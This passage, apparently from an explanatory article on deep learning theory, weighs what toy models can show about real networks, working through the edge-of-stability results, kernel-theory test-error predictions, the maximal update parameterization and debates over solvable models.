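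Rice argues that scientists can use a toy model to find out how a pattern in a real system depends on measurable quantities if the model and the system belong to the same universality class. Physicists say that systems share a class if they show the same large-scale pattern despite having different parts, as magnets and fluids do near certain critical temperatures. On this view, the pattern may arise for different reasons in the model and the real system, and scientists may rely on it without knowing why the two share it.

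In delayed generalization, a stronger penalty on large weights can shorten the delay whether it comes from leftover starting weights or from slowly changing features, so ridge regression could be a guide to the penalty's effect in both cases. But it wouldn't show what happens if a researcher froze the features, because a network that has to change its features to generalize would then never do so. Two systems that share a pattern for different reasons can respond differently to changes that the pattern doesn't cover. Under Rice's proposal, theorists also still have to measure the real system to establish that it belongs to a class.

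### The edge of stability

Theorists have taken one result about the size of the training step further towards real networks than most other results from toy models. Gradient flow leaves out step size by making steps infinitely small.

Suppose the loss is ½λx², where x is the error in a single weight and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so a step of size η changes the error to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

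Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1 and grows if λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.02, the threshold is 100:

| Curvature λ | Factor 1 − ηλ | Size of the error after 25 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.8 | 0.004 |
| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 95 |

A quadratic loss with many weights behaves the same way along each eigenvector of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Training is therefore stable only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, stays below 2/η. This holds for linear regression on any data. Real networks do not have quadratic losses, but a quadratic approximates any smooth loss near a given point. The calculation therefore suggests that training should diverge once the sharpness passes 2/η.

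In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the whole dataset at every step. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, which they called progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic model predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later.

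But the network did not diverge. The loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over long ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it in a range of architectures and tasks.

Two further experiments tested whether the threshold itself was responsible. In one, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when the network was back at the edge of stability. In the other, they used momentum, a method that carries over a fraction β of each step into the next. For quadratic losses, the two standard versions of momentum have thresholds of

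(2 + 2β)/η  and  (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η)

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the thresholds are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. The measured sharpness levelled off at the calculated threshold for each version and each β tested. This agreement across several plateaus is unlikely to be a coincidence, though a single plateau near 2/η could be.

The presence premise has limits here. Sharpness rose less in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. In the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, the Hessian barely changes, so there is no progressive sharpening. With stochastic gradient descent, the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. The clean version of the result describes training on the whole dataset at every step, which engineers almost never do.

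### Why training does not diverge

The two-weight network f(x) = abx, with loss ½(s − ab)², is enough to show how a network can escape divergence. Every pair of weights with ab = s fits perfectly, and at such a point the sharpness is a² + b². With s = 1, the sharpness is 2 at the weights (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient flow never changes a² − b². But a step of finite size, with error e = s − ab, turns it into

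(a² − b²)(1 − η²e²)

The weights therefore become more balanced whenever there is an error, and balanced solutions are flatter. If the sharpness is above 2/η, the error grows, the balancing speeds up, and eventually the sharpness falls below the threshold.

For example, suppose η = 0.02 and s = 1, and training starts with a sharpness of 110 and an error of 0.01. The error changes sign at every step and grows to about 7.5 after 40 steps. By then the sharpness has dropped below 100, so the swings die away and the network settles on a perfect fit with a sharpness of about 88. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this kind of escape in 2020 and called it a catapult.

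This network stabilizes itself, but it does not stay at the edge, because nothing pushes the sharpness back up once it has fallen. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) make the same point about two-layer networks and matrix factorization, of which the two-weight network is the smallest case. Both can converge despite a high sharpness, but their sharpness often ends further below 2/η than that of large networks. Zhu and colleagues constructed a simple function for which the sharpness ends just below 2/η and explained mathematically why it does. The small models therefore share the broad result that oscillation can lower the sharpness, but not all of them reproduce the value at which real networks end up. Theorists are still adding small models of this kind, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient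 Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

A more general explanation comes from Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*. They went one term beyond the quadratic approximation. Let x be the distance the weights have moved along the sharpest direction, S the sharpness, and y the amount by which S exceeds 2/η. The cubic term of the loss adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so large swings push the weights towards lower sharpness. In simplified form, each step changes the two quantities as follows:

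|x| becomes (1 + ηy)|x|

y becomes y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once they are large enough, the sharpness falls until y becomes negative. The swings then shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

Damian and colleagues compare this to Volterra's predators and prey, because excess sharpness makes the swings grow and the swings reduce the sharpness. The method that gave Volterra's averages works here too, if the steps are small enough to treat the change as continuous. The growth rate of the swings is y, and |x| returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so y averages zero. The average sharpness is then exactly 2/η, whatever α and β are. Likewise, y returns to its starting value, so x² averages 2α/β. If ordinary training raises the sharpness twice as fast,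 the average squared swing doubles, but the average sharpness stays the same.

This explains why the plateau sits at 2/η in networks that otherwise have little in common. It doesn't explain why the sharpness rises. Damian and colleagues assume that α is positive and that only one direction is unstable at a time. They checked the predictions against networks in standard settings. In one CIFAR-10 network trained with η = 0.02, the sharpness reached the threshold after about 2,200 steps and then stayed near 100.

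According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have proved that progressive sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, but nobody has explained it quantitatively in realistic nonlinear ones.

### Predicting the whole path

Knowing the average of the swings, a theorist can remove them from the description. If x² averages σ², the weights drift on average along

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

where L is the loss. Setting σ² = 2α/β keeps the sharpness at 2/η. The network then follows gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness, and the penalty is just strong enough to cancel the sharpening. Later work by Cohen and others, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), derives averaged paths of this kind for several training methods and finds that they accurately predict long stretches of training in real architectures.

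Calculating the predicted averaged path takes so much computing that it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. The prediction becomes less accurate as the step size grows, works better for squared error than for cross-entropy (the log loss), and may not work for networks with ReLU units. It applies only to training that uses the whole dataset at each step.

These results support different parts of the argument:

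| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation for quadratic losses | The theorem that steps become unstable above a curvature of 2/η | Whether networks ever reach that curvature |
| Measurements by Cohen and colleagues | Presence: the sharpness climbs to 2/η in many real architectures | Why it climbs |
| Small models | That oscillation can lower the sharpness instead of causing divergence | Whether larger networks stabilize for the same reason |
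| Cubic analysis by Damian and colleagues | Interference: what prevents the divergence that the quadratic model predicts | Why α is positive, and what several unstable directions do |
| Averaged paths | Size: how far the swings alter the course of training | Stochastic training and large networks |

Interference usually makes a toy result disappear. Here it removed the quadratic model's prediction of divergence but left its prediction of the threshold intact. This bears on Rice's objection. Assuming that the loss is quadratic does no harm when predicting where training becomes unstable, but it gives the wrong answer about what happens next. Whether a toy model splits into a true core and harmless false parts can therefore depend on which of its results a theorist wants to use.

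### A prediction from kernel theory that held

Loureiro and colleagues tested a formula for test error on photographs of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. They trained a three-layer network to tell garments worn above the waist from those worn below it. They then kept the features it had learned and replaced its last layer with one fitted to n images by ridge regression. Although the formula assumes that the features are normally distributed, which they are not, it closely matched the measured training and test errors as n varied, for features taken from several stages of training. It also predicted the peak at the interpolation threshold in the test on handwritten digits.

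A teacher-student formula can apply to a classifier of photographs even though no teacher network generated the labels. Loureiro and colleagues proved that, for squared error, the formula gives the same result for any teacher whose output is linear in its features and reproduces all the labels. The teacher enters the formula only through the average squared label and the correlation of each feature with the label, and both can be measured.

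They also explained why the false assumption does no harm. The errors of ridge regression depend on the features only through their variances and correlations, and random matrix theory shows that such quantities behave alike for a broad class of distributions. This explains the universality class and also indicates where it ends. The formula no longer matched when they counted misclassified images instead of measuring squared error, because that count depends on more than variances and correlations. It also failed for logistic regression, which uses log loss, on the task of telling animals from other things in CIFAR-10. The formula for logistic regression did work well on images from an artificial generator with labels from another network.

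The successful test is somewhat weaker than a forecast because Loureiro and colleagues measured the variances and correlations on the full 70,000 images before predicting the error for smaller samples. The formula's predictions become less accurate as n approaches the full dataset, because the student in the theory can eventually copy its teacher perfectly, while the real error does not fall to zero. The theory also takes the features as given, so it doesn't predict which features a network will learn.

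### A prediction that failed, and what followed

Linearized networks often overestimate how much data a network needs. Simon and colleagues support this conclusion by citing 2022 work by Vyas and colleagues and proofs by Ghorbani and colleagues. The presence premise, that the structure behind the toy model's result also exists in the real network, fails here because the calculation requires a fixed kernel, and a network whose features change doesn't have one.

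The failure is mainly quantitative, since both kinds of model improve with more data. Suppose that a kernel's error falls as n^(−0.2) and a network's as n^(−0.4). The kernel then needs 32 times as much data to halve its error, while the network needs about 5.7 times as much. Anyone who used the kernel to plan how much to enlarge the network's dataset would overestimate the increase needed to halve the error by more than five times, even though both errors fall as a power of n.

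Theorists responded by studying the infinite-width limit in which features do change. From it they derived the maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should scale with width.

Engineers can use these rules to choose settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. In an experiment with transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under the new one. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds part of this research, Simon compared the method to testing a small model of a bridge. Builders can learn about the real bridge from the model only if they know how stress and strain change with scale.

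Even this success isn't fully explained. Simon and colleagues note that the theory concerns infinite width, while engineers train models whose widths are far smaller than their datasets. Theorists have begun to measure how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows.

### Testing real networks directly

Agreement among toy models can still add evidence when a researcher can measure an effect in a real network, but it may add much less. In the earlier example, three independent agreements raised the probability that a given network shows a result from 0.40 to 0.57. Suppose a direct test detects the result 95% of the time when it is there and falsely reports it 5% of the time when it is not. A positive test alone raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.93. Adding the three agreements raises it to 0.96, a gain of 3 percentage points, compared with 17 without the test.

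Direct tests are also unusually easy in this field, because researchers can repeat a training run with one change. The edge of stability shows why such tests are useful. Researchers noticed signs of it in trained networks before theorists could explain it, and most of the small models came after Cohen and colleagues described it. Theorists chose those models because they reproduce the effect, so the models' agreement does not test it.

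But the measurements alone would have been hard to interpret. Theory connects a sharpness plateau at 200 in one run with a plateau at 300 in another, because each equals 2 divided by that run's step size. The measurements also do not show which mechanism holds the sharpness there. In a small model, a theorist can remove the force that raises the sharpness and see what happens without it, as in the two-weight network, which settles at 88. Some networks are also too expensive to train more than once or twice, so predictions about them have to come from smaller ones.

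Researchers can also apply robustness analysis to real networks by checking whether an effect appears across architectures and datasets. Simon and colleagues collect several examples. Image generators built from transformers and from convolutional networks produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models get larger and better. Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and should therefore have a simple explanation.

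This version avoids Harris's objection that agreement between toy models is a fact about the models, since each network that shows the effect is itself an instance of it. But the networks may not be independent evidence. Networks with different architectures often learn from the same images or similar text, so what they have in common may come from the data. Simon and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that studying networks may be a way of studying the structure of data. This version also leaves open what counts as the same result. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that the apparent convergence of representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

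### The case for solvable models and its critics

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved exactly and then used as guides to more complicated systems. On this view, toy models mainly suggest which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in large networks. Simon and colleagues do not claim that solvable models prove anything about those networks. They add that a complete theory of deep learning will have to cover the toy models too, so their solutions may become parts of it.

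In 2025, Nam and colleagues called on theorists to solve layerwise linear models first. These are networks, such as deep linear networks, whose output is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed. The two-weight network is the smallest of them, and its behavior supports the proposal. It has a plateau, lazy and rich regimes, and a way of escaping solutions that are too sharp, all of which have counterparts in larger networks.

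The toy model's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones. If both weights start equal and close to zero, the sharpness falls from s to s/2 and then climbs to 2s, a fourfold rise from its lowest point. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, about 350 times. The toy model correctly predicts that sharpness rises but not by how much, which a theorist would need to know to choose a step size for the VGG network. It is reasonable to solve layerwise linear models first, provided that theorists then measure how far each result carries over to real networks.

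Sceptics doubt that work on toy models will carry over to real networks at all. Simon and colleagues report the objections that decades of research have not produced a theory, and that the objects theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. In the Imbue interview, the company's co-founder Josh Albrecht said that theory has a reputation among practitioners for being "kind of useless or pointless", because experiments are so far ahead of it.

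Simon and colleagues reply that large neural networks are recent, that experiments now give theorists quick feedback, and that theories of small parts of the problem are already useful. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for choosing training settings as networks grow, and tangent-kernel methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. These examples are a better response to the objection that theory is useless than to the objection that toy models are too primitive. Researchers found scaling laws by measuring large networks, and they confirmed the rules for training settings by testing them at several widths. They did not rely on agreement among toy models as evidence about large ones in either case.

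Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. Experiments by Loureiro and colleagues support this, since the same formula for logistic regression worked on generated images but failed on real ones. Simon and colleagues also concede that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture, and propose such predictions as a decisive test. To pass, a toy model would have to predict a real network's exponents correctly before anyone trained the network.
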